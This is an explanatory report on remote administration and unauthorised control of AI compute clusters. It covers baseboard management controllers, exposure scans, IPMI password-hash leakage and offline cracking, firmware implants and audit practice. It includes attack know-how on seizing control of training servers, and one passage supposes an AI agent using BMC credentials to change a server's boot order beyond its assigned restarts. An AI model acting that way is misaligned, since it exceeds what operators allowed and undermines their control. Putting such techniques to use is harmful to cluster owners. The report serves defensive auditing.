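# Remote administrative access and unauthorised control of AI compute and serving infrastructure

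## What is remote administration of AI hardware, and when is it unauthorised?

Remote administration means managing a computer over a network, which includes switching it on and off, installing software, changing settings and repairing faults. Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on it. Companies train and run these systems on clusters, which are groups of hundreds or thousands of servers containing graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Few people ever enter the halls that house these servers. A cluster's owner, the company that operates it, the makers of its parts and outside support contractors may all have remote access to the machines. They use the management plane, which is the set of controllers, networks, accounts and software for administering the cluster, as distinct from the equipment that runs its workloads.

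Much remote administration goes through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on a server's motherboard that can turn the server on or off, configure it and reinstall it independently of its operating system. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that allow remote control even when the system is shut down. Anyone who controls the BMC therefore has extensive control over the server, and may leave no trace in its operating system.

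### One command, from laptop to server

Suppose an engineer at home has to reinstall a GPU server that no longer starts. The server is an NVIDIA DGX B300, which has eight GPUs.

Her laptop connects to a VPN gateway, a machine at the edge of the data centre's network that checks her identity and opens an encrypted tunnel into it. In *Security*, a page of the manual for the slightly older DGX B200, NVIDIA recommends a dedicated management network behind a firewall for the BMC. It suggests adding a VPN server if someone needs to reach the BMC from outside, for instance because the machine is in another company's building. Once connected, the engineer logs in to a management server. Supermicro, another server maker, advises data centres to restrict direct internet traffic to BMCs and to manage all of them from such a server, on a range of private addresses reserved for the purpose.

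From there her command travels over the out-of-band network. Out-of-band management is administration through a separate controller and network that work even when the server's operating system is off. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes the company's reference design for large clusters, in which this network connects the management ports of nearly all the equipment, including servers, switches, storage and the power units in the racks. NVIDIA sees no case in which an ordinary user needs direct access to those ports.

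The command reaches the BMC through one of two standard protocols, IPMI or the newer Redfish. The BMC checks the username and password and, if the account has administrator rights, carries out the command. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists what such an account can do to a DGX B300. The engineer can cut the power immediately or ask the operating system to shut down cleanly. She can mount a disk image stored on another machine, which then works much like a disc inserted in the server's own drive. She can also change the boot order, the list of places where the server looks for an operating system when it starts. By combining these functions, she can restart the server from an installer of her choosing and install a new operating system. She can also replace the firmware (the built-in software) of the BMC itself, of the BIOS that starts the server, and of the tray that holds the GPUs.

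The BMC also has a web page, which NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes. The page offers a remote console, where the engineer can see the server's screen and type as if she were sitting in front of it. She can also add and remove user accounts, view the event and audit logs, and erase some of those logs, which can make it harder to find out later who used the server.

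Other makers' equipment works similarly. Cisco's guide to one of its GPU servers separates out-of-band procedures, which run on a BMC with a Redfish service, from procedures on the host (the server itself, with its operating system). Network switches can also have BMCs, and NVIDIA documents how an administrator updates a switch's firmware through one.

### Administration through the operating system

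Most daily administration of a cluster is in-band, meaning that it goes through the software running on the servers and over the network that users also depend on. It has several levels. The administrator of a job scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to machines, can start, stop or move those jobs. An administrator of the operating system can install programs, read files and inspect the memory of running programs. Where a provider splits one physical server into several virtual machines, a layer called the hypervisor keeps them apart. Whoever runs the hypervisor can pause or delete a customer's virtual machine and, without special hardware protection, read its memory.

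All of these channels need a working operating system on the host, and they tend to leave traces where security software looks. The BMC can run without the host's operating system. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers warn that BMCs often run outside the usual monitoring, and that an intruder who takes one over may keep access in ways that are difficult or even impossible to detect.

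Control at a lower level usually brings control of the levels above it. The BMC's administrator can replace the operating system and the scheduler's software, whereas the scheduler's administrator cannot normally replace a server's firmware. Control of the BMC does not by itself reveal which model is training on the machine, and reading a customer's data takes further steps. NVIDIA's researchers showed on a test machine that those steps can be short. From the BMC, they reached a command line on the host without any of the host's passwords, and they found its disk unencrypted. Secure Boot, a check that refuses unapproved software when a server starts, was off on that machine, but the team also confirmed that it could switch Secure Boot off from the BMC. An operator therefore cannot count on Secure Boot as an independent barrier if the BMC's firmware has flaws that allow this.

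Out-of-band management is often only partly separate from the in-band network physically. In NVIDIA's reference design, the two networks share the same physical Ethernet, and virtual segments keep them apart. The design also announces routes for both to the customer's own network. On a DGX B300, administrators can set up an internal link that lets programs on the host send commands to the BMC using a BMC account. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* warns that unplugging a BMC's dedicated port does not stop access through a port it shares with the server. Because the separation depends on configuration, an auditor has to check it on each machine.

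### The four zones of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones, a scheme they adapted from earlier work on scientific supercomputers by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST opened their draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, for public comment in July 2026.

| Zone | What happens there | Equipment that matters for control |
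|---|---|---|
| Computing | Preparing data, training models, answering requests | GPU servers with their BMCs and DPUs; high-speed switches |
| Data storage | Keeping datasets and models | Storage servers with their BMCs |
| Access | Checking users and administrators, receiving requests to models, moving data in and out | VPN gateways, firewalls, routers |
| Management | Configuring machines, scheduling jobs, managing identities, logging and monitoring | Management servers; the out-of-band network |

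Guo and Tomlinson describe BMCs as sitting on the motherboards of compute and storage nodes and connecting to the Management Zone through out-of-band networks. A BMC is therefore physically in one zone but belongs to another through its network connection, so an intruder who takes it over has crossed the boundary between them.

The other placements in the table follow from what each device does. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system, and providers often use it to enforce the separation between customers. NVIDIA compares its BlueField DPU to "a server embedded within the server itself". In the mode NVIDIA recommends, software on the host has no direct access to the DPU, and a cloud provider can run the networking and storage there. A server rented whole to one customer may therefore contain a second computer that the provider controls, with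 its own BMC. Switches are divided similarly, with their data ports in the Computing Zone and their management ports on the out-of-band network.

VPN gateways, firewalls and routers belong in the Access Zone because that is where administrators prove who they are. These are edge devices, the machines through which outside traffic enters a network. An intruder who controls one is at the start of the path the engineer took from her laptop.

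The scheme only partly covers who can control the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson discuss threats from suppliers and insiders, but leave the supply chain, staff, building, and power and cooling controls to a companion effort. The scheme has no zone for a chip maker that holds a firmware signing key.

### When control is unauthorised

Unauthorised control is the power to run, stop, read or change a machine's workload or firmware without the consent of the party entitled to decide, whether or not anyone uses that power. For example, a former contractor whose BMC password still works has unauthorised control of a server even if he never logs in again. This is true only if he has no right to decide about the machine and nobody with that right agreed to let him keep access.

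Data theft is distinct from unauthorised control of hardware. Guo and Tomlinson describe model distillation, in which someone sends a model many queries, each of which may look legitimate, and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. This takes something valuable without giving the imitator control of any machine. An intruder can also gain control without stealing anything, for example by acquiring the power to switch off a thousand servers during a training run. The two can occur together, since access to a server's memory is a good way to steal a model, but each has to be proved separately.

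A tenant is a customer whose workloads run on infrastructure that a provider also rents to others. A tenant that trains a model its contract forbids is misusing machines it properly rented, but this is not unauthorised control, because the provider agreed to let the tenant choose the workloads and can still stop them. If a stranger runs the same job with the tenant's stolen password, that is unauthorised control, though only over the tenant's share of the cluster.

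The word "entitled" in the definition is hard to apply because at least four parties may have a say over a rented server. The owner bought the machine and may sell or scrap it. The operator, sometimes a different company, has to restart it and update its firmware. The tenant decides what runs during the rental and who may read it. The hardware maker writes and signs the firmware, and may have a support contract that lets its engineers log in. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among tenants, model owners and operators, which leaves out hardware makers even though everyone else depends on their firmware. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, reads the NIST draft as treating security as a shared responsibility while placing most of the emphasis on operators. That emphasis makes sense because operators hold the Management Zone, but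 an operator cannot consent on a tenant's behalf unless the contract allows it.

One party can approve a login that another party has never heard of. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain US Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by Americans with security clearances called "digital escorts". The arrangement began about a decade before the reports and, ProPublica found, went unnoticed by Pentagon officials under three presidents. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the practice, but ProPublica obtained the security plan the company had submitted and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China. This is strong evidence against informed consent, though Microsoft could have disclosed the practice elsewhere. According to ProPublica, the department's later rules require logs that identify the escort and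 the person escorted, their country of origin, the commands and the changed settings. Although this case involved a government cloud rather than an AI cluster, the same thing can happen wherever a vendor's staff maintain machines for somebody else.

### Who might hold it

An outside intruder who steals a password or exploits a flaw acts without anyone's consent, and a BMC is a valuable target. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warned jointly with CISA that attackers could use BMCs to disable security features such as Secure Boot, manipulate data on attached storage and spread malicious code across a network (NSA, 2023). NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely deployed BMC firmware package and built nine working exploits, then worked with its supplier, American Megatrends, on the repairs. This was a laboratory study of a single package, so it doesn't measure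 how often intruders succeed in the field.

A vendor can exceed its authority while holding a valid login and a contract. For example, a support engineer might log in to update one component and leave behind an account that nobody requested. Most of the logged activity would be genuine maintenance, so a reviewer could identify the unauthorised account only by comparing the log with the work order.

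An insider works for the party that is entitled to decide, and uses the access that comes with the job against that party. Guo and Tomlinson count contractors as insiders, along with employees and administrators, which blurs the line between insiders and vendors. A workable way to tell them apart is by whose rules the person broke. An insider breaks the rules of the organisation that owns or runs the machines, while a vendor's engineer may follow all of his own company's instructions and still go beyond what the customer agreed to.

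Guo and Tomlinson also class AI agents, programs built on AI models that take actions on their own, as "insiders", because they act autonomously. An agent assigned to restart failed jobs might have credentials that also open the BMCs. If it uses them to change a server's boot order, it goes beyond the restarts the operator consented to, even though nobody has broken in and perhaps nobody intended any harm. The case is awkward because people describe an agent's task in words, while the account's technical permissions may allow much more. A log that records only the account's name will not show whether a person or an agent gave the command.

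### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Telling whether somebody has changed a machine requires three ideas from computer security. The first is firmware, which is software stored in a hardware component. It runs below the operating system and survives its reinstallation and, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, can also survive the replacement of a disk. A modern server holds a lot of it. NVIDIA's example inventory for a DGX B300 has 66 entries, and an administrator can update the firmware in parts including the power supplies and the separate chips that verify the BMC and the BIOS.

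A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. An attacker who could only guess would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number, to find a second file that matches a given hash. An auditor who knows the hash of the approved firmware can therefore recognise an exact copy without reading the code.

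A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The maker keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It computes *s = Sign(private key, H(m))* and ships *s* with the firmware. The receiving device hashes the file and runs *Verify(public key, H(m), s)*, which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact file. On the DGX B200, the Secure Flash feature uses this kind of check to block unsigned firmware.

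A firmware file with a valid signature may still have flaws, and the signature does not show who installed the file or whether the machine's owner wanted it. It also does not prove that the file is current, because an old release with known defects still carries its maker's genuine signature. The DGX B300 by default accepts only firmware newer than what it already has, but an administrator can override that rule.

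Secure Boot depends on its list of trusted keys as much as on its cryptography. The U.S. Department of Defense's *UEFI Defensive Practices Guidance* says that Secure Boot checks the signatures on drivers and boot loaders before they run, using a database of keys and hashes that vendors can update and device owners can customise. Whoever edits that database decides which software counts as approved, so it also matters who is entitled to edit it.

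### What an audit has to answer

An auditor needs to establish who can take control of the cluster, who has done so, and what is running on it now. The first requires a list of every account, key, network path and contract that reaches a BMC, a DPU, a hypervisor or a scheduler, including those nobody has used for years. The second depends on records of past actions, some of which an administrator may be able to erase. For the third, the auditor compares hashes of the firmware and software on each machine with the approved values. Attestation, a signed report of those hashes, is meant to allow this comparison to be done remotely. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a server may be running exactly the approved firmware while a forgotten support account can still replace it.

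## How exposed are the controllers that manage AI servers?

The risk from a forgotten account depends partly on who can reach the BMC it opens. Security researchers measure this by sending requests to internet addresses and recording which ones respond as BMCs. A BMC is exposed if a stranger can send it requests, exploitable if the stranger could then take control, for instance through a weak password or a firmware flaw, and compromised once someone has taken control. Nearly all the published numbers measure exposure or exploitability. Proof of compromise is rare, and no public count separates GPU servers from other machines.

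### BMCs on the public internet

On 6 May 2026 the Israeli security company Lava used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for machines that answer IPMI requests from the public internet. It found 36,872 baseboard management controllers (BMCs), most of them in Supermicro hardware, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*. More than 14,000 were in the United States, according to The Hacker News.

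Lava counted addresses rather than machines. BTW Media points out that one address can lead to several machines or pass to a new owner, so the number of data centres or companies involved can't be worked out from the total. Supermicro's large share may also reflect how many servers it has sold.

HD Moore published a larger study in August 2026 and described it in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. He co-founded runZero, which sells software for finding devices on networks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He ran 79 Shodan searches, each for one class of management device, and merged the results into a list of 170,869 addresses. His scanner tried 63 network ports and sent five IPMI commands that need no login. Of the 126,151 machines that answered, he classified 83,659 as BMCs and 27,796 as decoys, which defenders set up to attract and study intruders.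 The rest were mainly devices he could not classify and serial console servers, which give remote access to equipment through its text console.

Press totals differ mostly because they count different things. Many BMCs respond to Redfish but not IPMI. Of the 126,151 machines in the scan, 84,765 responded to Redfish and 40,634 to IPMI. Another of Moore's slides puts the IPMI count at 50,945, which Network World rounded to 51,000. According to that article, he had combined the Shodan results with IPMI probes of the whole IPv4 address range. That could explain the higher count, although Moore does not reconcile the two slides.

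The figure of 86,000 comes from TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* and covers all exposed BMCs, whether or not they answer IPMI. Moore's Black Hat slides give both 83,659 and 82,455, so the 86,000 probably comes from a different run of the same count. The machines that answer IPMI are largely a subset of these BMCs, so adding the totals would count many of them twice.

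Most of this exposure seems to be accidental. Many servers have one network port that the BMC shares with the host. If the BMC's settings reset, it can automatically request an address on whatever network the cable leads to, and Moore told Network World that such mistakes are the usual cause. Such exposure has long been common. Moore cites a 2013 census that found about 100,000 exposed controllers, roughly 40% of them vulnerable. DIVD, a Dutch group that looks for vulnerable systems and warns their owners, ran worldwide scans in December 2022 and January 2023, but the methods differ too much to show whether exposure has fallen since the census.

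### Password data before login

Of the 36,872 BMCs in Lava's scan, 24,650 (67%) released data derived from a password before login. Moore's scan found 24,129 machines that did the same. It is reassuring that the counts are close, but both researchers found their targets through Shodan, so both could have missed the same machines.

The weakness is CVE-2013-4786, its number in the public catalogue of known security flaws. It comes from the IPMI 2.0 standard of 2004. During the login exchange, the BMC proves that it knows the account's password before the person connecting has to prove anything. It does this by computing

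*c = HMAC(password, v)*

and sending *c*. HMAC is a kind of hash that mixes a secret into its input. The input *v* consists of values such as the username and the random numbers for that session, all of which the person connecting already has. That person can guess a password, repeat the calculation on another computer and compare the result with *c*. If the two match, the guess was right.

A BMC that follows the standard has to send *c*, so there is no patch. Moore explains that the standard also requires the BMC to store the actual password rather than only a one-way hash of it, because the calculation uses the password itself. Somebody who can read the BMC's storage can therefore usually recover its passwords too.

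Offline guessing does not trigger failed-login alerts or lock the account, because the BMC never receives a wrong password. The attacker sends the BMC one request, then tests billions of passwords elsewhere. The attacker's first login attempt may therefore use the correct password. An operator could still notice the original request, but only if somebody collects and reads traffic records from the management network.

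The attacker also needs a valid username. NVIDIA's researchers confirmed in the BMC firmware study described above that the 2013 weakness was still present. They reported that they could find valid usernames from small differences in how long the BMC took to respond. On many machines, an attacker could skip this step because Supermicro's default username is "ADMIN".

Supermicro used to ship its servers with "ADMIN" as the password as well. It changed this in response to a Californian law, and each new server now has its own password, printed on a sticker on the chassis. The password consists of exactly ten capital letters, which gives

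26¹⁰ = 141,167,095,653,376

possibilities, or about 141 trillion. Nobody could try that many at a login page. Help Net Security reports an estimate of one hour for eight GPUs to try them all offline, which works out at about 39 billion guesses a second. On average the right password would turn up after half that time. Adding two more capital letters would lengthen the full search to 676 hours, or four weeks. At the same speed, 16 random characters drawn from capitals, small letters and digits would take about 39 billion years.

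HPE's factory passwords are eight characters long and use only capital letters and digits. In Lava's laboratory, a server with eight GPUs searched every possible combination in 32 seconds. The test did not measure how many HPE servers still use their factory passwords.

Many owners choose even weaker passwords. Lava matched a password from a public word list to a named account on 2,340 of the exposed BMCs. Another 6,240 returned data for an empty username, and that data matched a weak password. Matching a guessed password is not the same as logging in, so the evidence does not establish Techzine's claim that these BMCs accepted a blank username during login.

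Lava also tested two Supermicro servers at an American GPU rental company whose published policy permits such tests. It recovered both factory passwords. According to BTW Media, the researchers did not log in, and the company later closed the exposure.

Supermicro accepted that the attack was plausible and repeated its advice to change the default password. It also promised to consider longer passwords or a wider range of characters for future hardware. Those changes would not help servers already in use, whose owners have to change the passwords themselves.

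Moore found the same problem in a sample of company networks, where he recovered the factory passwords of 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations. Only six of the controllers were on the public internet. Almost all of the 694 were iLO 4, an older generation of HPE's BMC. He found one iLO 5 and no iLO 6 still using its factory password, but he searched only for passwords made of eight digits, so the count may understate the problem in newer machines. Of the 694 controllers, 269 ran the last firmware HPE issued for iLO 4, so their owners had kept the software up to date but never changed the password.

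### The flaws Moore reported in 2026

A strong password does not help if an attacker can bypass the login. Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and unpacked as many as it could. The researchers translated the machine code into a more readable form and had several AI language models look for faults. They then tried to disprove each suspected fault, ran some of the firmware in emulators, and tested the most promising cases on nine physical servers.

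The researchers confirmed 123 flaws across 31 vendors and rated nine critical and 14 high. Most can be exploited only by someone with a valid login. Four sequences of flaws, in the firmware of three vendors, need no login and give an attacker administrator rights on the BMC. These sequences account for much of the rise in exploitability because so many machines run the affected firmware.

Moore gave two sets of rates in the same week. The Black Hat slides count machines that somebody could enter without a credential. The version of *Lights Out* that Moore presented at DEF CON, another security conference, also counts machines with default or weak passwords.

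| Share of devices | Public internet | Sample of internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| No credential needed, from flaws known before (Black Hat) | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| No credential needed, with the new flaws (Black Hat) | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Easily entered, before (DEF CON) | 8% | 12% |
| Easily entered, with the new flaws (DEF CON) | 21% | 30% |
| Release a password hash before login (Black Hat) | 18.6% | 47.4% |

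The wider definition explains why the DEF CON rates start higher, but not why the final rate for the internet is lower, at 21% instead of 22.9%. Moore gives no reason for the lower rate.

The internal sample comes from 130,448 devices on the networks of runZero's customers, who may not be typical of other companies. Its rates look worse than the internet rates partly because decoys make up about a fifth of the internet total, while the internal total has none. Moore's scanner skipped the decoys, but he left them in the denominator. Without them, the internet rate after the new findings would be about 29%, almost the same as the internal rate.

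This result suggests that BMCs behind a firewall are less safe than commonly assumed. An intruder who has taken over an office computer or VPN gateway is already past the firewall, and may find that nearly a third of the BMCs within reach are easy to enter.

Outsiders cannot yet check all of this. The 123 findings led to 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. At DEF CON, Moore left out part of the talk because vendors were still working on fixes. *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected, and runZero promises to publish details as the disclosure deadlines pass.

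On 15 September, runZero's *Lights Out* (2026) disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI, which let an attacker bypass the login or raise the privileges of an ordinary account. In one of the flaws, an attacker can make the BMC check a login against a default key in OpenBMC's public code instead of the account's password. OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware that many companies adapt for their own products. According to Network World, it is in Supermicro's newest generation of servers and NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs, and Intel, Google and other large cloud companies also use it.

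A flaw in shared code affects many products at once, and repairs take longer to spread because each vendor has to build the fix into its own firmware and each operator then has to install it. In 2021, Google's security researchers found an earlier flaw of this kind in OpenBMC, a login bypass in its IPMI software with the maximum severity score of 10. On 23 September 2026, runZero's *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* analysed a flaw in Lenovo's BMC firmware that gives an attacker full privileges on the controller. "N-day" means that the flaw was already public, so the risk comes from machines that nobody has updated.

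### Documented break-ins

On 25 June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. The flaw is in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware of American Megatrends (AMI), and lets an attacker bypass the Redfish login. It too has the maximum severity score.

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found over 1,000 servers online that might be open to such an attack, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*. An intruder could install malicious software, restart a server endlessly or damage it by raising the voltage. The press report *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* adds that an intruder can use one BMC to reach the others on its network.

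A listing means that CISA has accepted evidence of real attacks. It does not show who the attackers or victims were, how many servers were entered, how long the attackers stayed or whether any of the servers held GPUs. An operator that finds the flaw in its own servers has good reason to update them quickly and look for signs of entry, but cannot conclude from the flaw alone that somebody has broken in.

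Attackers used BMCs before 2025. Moore dates their use in break-ins to 2017 and 2018, and lists a much-exploited flaw in HPE's iLO and a separate ransomware campaign called JungleSec. A flaw may be missing from the catalogue simply because nobody was watching the controllers.

The best-documented case of lasting control is iLOBleed, malware that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found in the firmware of HPE iLO 4 controllers in 2021. It had been there since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command.

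Wiping or replacing a server's disks does not remove malicious firmware from the BMC, because the BMC stores its firmware, settings and user accounts on its own memory chip. An intruder may not need malicious firmware, since an extra administrator account on the BMC also survives.

Updating the BMC's firmware should overwrite malware, unless the malware controls the update process. iLOBleed faked the installation of the new version and remained in place. The version number reported by a compromised BMC is therefore unreliable, because the malware can display the one the administrator expects.

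Lava's researchers found weaker evidence of another intrusion. The login page of one exposed iLO 4 displayed a ransom demand for 0.3 bitcoin and a claim that the server's data was encrypted. Somebody had clearly changed the page, but it is unconfirmed whether they encrypted anything, and one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

### How much of the evidence concerns GPU servers

Very little of the published evidence on exposed controllers directly concerns AI servers. Lava and Moore published counts by country, manufacturer or type of device, but none by whether a server contains GPUs. Lava's two test machines belonged to a GPU provider, but the published accounts do not specify whether those machines contained GPUs. One of Lava's researchers told The Hacker News that the exposure affected modern Supermicro and HPE servers at GPU providers, some with their factory passwords,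 but gave no number. Network World reports that some of the devices Moore studied carry a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and are reachable through a web login with no password, but it does not say how many.

There is better evidence that GPU servers can have the same flaws. BeyondMachines lists the HPE Cray XD670, a server built for eight GPUs, among the models affected by the MegaRAC flaw. Moore's results include NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. These machines use the same families of BMC firmware as ordinary servers, so a flaw in that firmware affects any of them running the vulnerable version.

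The exposure rates do not carry over to AI servers in the same way. A large AI company with a well-separated management network may have no BMCs on the internet, while a small neocloud (a company that mainly rents out GPUs) could have left many exposed. The surveys cannot show which is more common, and the only way to find out whether a particular cluster is exposed is to inspect it.

### Auditing a cluster's BMCs

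An audit starts with an inventory. BMCs rarely appear in ordinary asset lists or vulnerability scans, according to a security executive cited in SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*. To find them, an auditor can compare purchase records with the addresses in use on every network, including the production network, where a BMC on a shared port may appear. The inventory should record a named owner, model and firmware version for each controller, and should include DPUs and their BMCs.

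Moore's team has released OOBscan, a free scanner that recognises 95 products and runs 116 checks. All the population figures in his Black Hat talk came from it. Some of its functions go beyond detection and try the login bypasses, so an auditor should agree in writing with the operator on which functions to use. The scanner can miss a controller that is switched off or behind a firewall, so a clean scan doesn't replace checking the purchase records.

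The operator should next isolate the management network by blocking IPMI's usual port, UDP 623, at the edge of the data centre and making administrators connect through a VPN or a dedicated gateway. Moore recommends turning IPMI off where the hardware allows it and using only Redfish, which also has flaws but gives attackers fewer ways in. He also recommends a dedicated network port for each BMC and, where possible, a separate virtual network for each device. Otherwise an intruder who controls one BMC can attack its neighbours directly. The auditor should test the separation from several places, including a customer's rented server, because providers sometimes leave the management network open to customers.

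On many machines, an administrator of the host can send commands to the BMC without a BMC password, through an internal channel called KCS that network rules do not cover. That person could add a BMC account and keep it after losing access to the host. Moore advises operators to disable the channel, and some providers that rent out whole servers already do.

The operator should check the BMC's firmware before replacing passwords, because an intruder who controls the BMC could read a new password as soon as somebody sets it. The check should compare the firmware with the maker's approved copy, using a method that does not rely on the BMC to report what it is running. Attestation can help if a separate chip measures the firmware. A valid signature is weaker evidence, since researchers have found ways around some BMCs' signature checks.

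Each BMC then needs its own long, random password and preferably a hard-to-guess username. The operator should delete unused accounts and replace the credentials for every protocol. In one version of Huawei's openUBMC firmware, Moore found a default key for SNMP, a protocol for monitoring devices. The key gave full administrator rights, still worked after a password reset, and would have been missed by an auditor who checked only the web login.

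Lava's scan shows exposure on a single day, as does an audit of one cluster. A BMC can end up on the wrong network after a reset, a repair or a motherboard replacement. Operators should therefore repeat the scans on a schedule and after maintenance, from both the internet and inside the network, and compare each result with the inventory. If a scan finds a controller that isn't in the inventory, they need to find out who connected it and who has been able to log in since.

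## What access do cloud providers and contractors keep to rented clusters?

A company that rents its GPUs can do only part of such an audit itself, because the BMCs and the management network belong to the provider. The service the company has bought largely determines what the provider's staff can do through them.

### From bare hardware to a fully managed cluster

Lambda, an American AI cloud provider, rents out clusters in which each customer has its own servers, switches and storage. Its *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes three levels of service. At the lowest, the customer gets "bare metal", meaning servers with no provider software between the hardware and the customer's operating system.

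| Level | Who administers the servers | Remote access Lambda keeps | What Lambda does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal, physical support only | The customer, with root access (full administrator rights) | None after handover, unless the customer grants it for a limited time | Repairs hardware when the customer files a ticket |
| Managed | The customer and Lambda together | Standing access, which the customer can revoke | Maintains the cluster in agreed time windows |
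| Managed Kubernetes | Lambda alone | Exclusive control of the servers | Patches and runs the whole cluster, while the customer submits jobs |

At the managed level, Lambda promises never to act without notice and permission, and it gives the customer audit logs of its staff's actions. These terms limit how Lambda may use its access, but Lambda keeps that access between maintenance windows.

Customers of Lambda's managed Kubernetes service cannot log in to the servers, so they can't look for unfamiliar accounts or install their own monitoring beneath Kubernetes. Lambda's engineers are the only administrators of the operating system and could read a model while it trains. Lambda tells customers that it has no remote access to their data unless they grant it or choose this service.

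The physical-only level gives the provider the least access, but a customer will find it hard to confirm that the provider has none. Every Lambda cluster has a management network that connects the BMCs, the DPUs and the power units. A smaller emergency network has its own firewall and a backup internet link. Lambda also installs management servers to monitor the cluster's health. Lambda does not explain in either document who holds the BMC passwords after handover, or what happens to the management servers when a customer chooses physical support only. Presumably Lambda hands them over or cuts its connection, but a customer would be wise to get the answer in writing. Lambda's employees also still enter the building to replace parts, and an engineer who replaces a motherboard usually installs a new BMC.

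A cloud with no connection to the provider's network still needs an administrator. Google sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own building, with no connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud. Google says upgrades and other infrastructure work there do not involve access to sensitive customer data, but the system's security design includes emergency access, with an audit record, for faults that the normal tools can't fix.

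### SemiAnalysis's tests of rented clusters

Lambda's documents describe how its clusters should work. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report what they found on clusters they rented or borrowed from many providers. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers the chip and data centre industry and rates GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026 they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. With an ordinary customer's access, they mostly compared software versions with the minimums in public security bulletins and checked for configuration mistakes. They did not look for new flaws.

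One provider confirmed that its infrastructure key gave root access to every server in the cluster without a password. Anyone who copied the key would have had the same access. Sharing a key also makes it harder to trace who used it, because login records identify only the key.

Another provider gave its tenants a dashboard for monitoring their servers. The dashboard displayed each tenant's own data, but the credential it used to fetch that data could read the logs and measurements of every tenant, including banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. This data included how busy each GPU was, project names, how full the storage was and how many requests some models were receiving. The credential gave no control over anybody's machines, but an intruder could use the information to choose a target.

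Nanos and colleagues also list BMC networks left open to tenants among the faults that revealed information about other customers. Many BMCs have weak passwords or known flaws, so a tenant who can reach a neighbour's BMC may need little more to take control of the neighbour's server.

The high-speed fabric between GPU servers had similar problems. Many clusters use InfiniBand, a network that separates customers with partition keys, so that each server should reach only the machines in its own partitions. One provider had created a private partition for the testers but left the default one active, so the testers saw 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which revealed the names of other customers. They stopped the test there. This case seems to date from November 2025, before the main round of testing, because the provider's marketing staff later asked SemiAnalysis to remove a published sentence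 about it. On a second cluster, the testers' four servers could not reach each other over the fabric, yet the testers could find 80 machines on it. That provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before commissioning was finished.

The most serious fault let one tenant run code in another's environment. The provider had put several customers on shared Kubernetes control software, and the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. Nanos and colleagues confirmed the fault by attacking a second account that the provider had set up for them. Another tenant was a company that serves AI models to the public, so an intruder could have read its users' requests and perhaps altered the answers. The provider fixed the cluster after several reminders, mainly by upgrading the software. In a case like this, the party with unauthorised control would be another customer, who has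 a valid account and a contract but no right to anything outside its own share of the cluster.

The article is good evidence that these faults occur at commercial GPU clouds, but it can't show how common they are. It doesn't say how many of the 32 clusters had each fault, and it covers only providers that supplied a cluster for testing, which may be better or worse than the rest. Most of these providers are unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. SemiAnalysis also sells research on the industry and promotes its own ratings, so it has a reason to stress the differences between providers. However, it notified every provider, and it reports that for each fault it either received written confirmation of a fix or checked the repair itself. It does not claim that any real intruder had used the faults.

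Customers with enough bargaining power already limit the provider's access. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI developers rent bare metal and generally give the provider's operators only read access to their systems. This keeps the provider's staff out of the operating system, but it also makes the tenant the administrator of a machine that contains the provider's DPU.

### Whom does the DPU trust?

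A DPU can keep customers apart only if the tenant can't change what runs on the card. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways of running its BlueField cards. In NIC mode, the card acts as an ordinary network adapter, and on a BlueField-3 its processor cores are inactive. In DPU mode, those cores control all the traffic between the server and the network, but the host's administrator can still manage the card. In zero-trust mode, the cores also control the traffic, but the host is blocked from managing the card. This mode can, for example, disable RShim, a direct link between the host and the card, and prevent the host from replacing the card's firmware.

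Cards sold as DPUs ship in ordinary DPU mode, which trusts the host. This default is reasonable for a company that runs its own data centre, where the same staff manage both the host and the DPU. In a bare-metal cloud, however, the tenant administers the host, and the DPU is supposed to restrict what the tenant can do. According to NVIDIA's manual, the host can also change the card from DPU mode to NIC mode by default, although a provider can lock this setting. On a BlueField-3, this change would shut down the provider's software on the card. How much the tenant could then reach depends on whether the provider's network switches also isolate the tenant.

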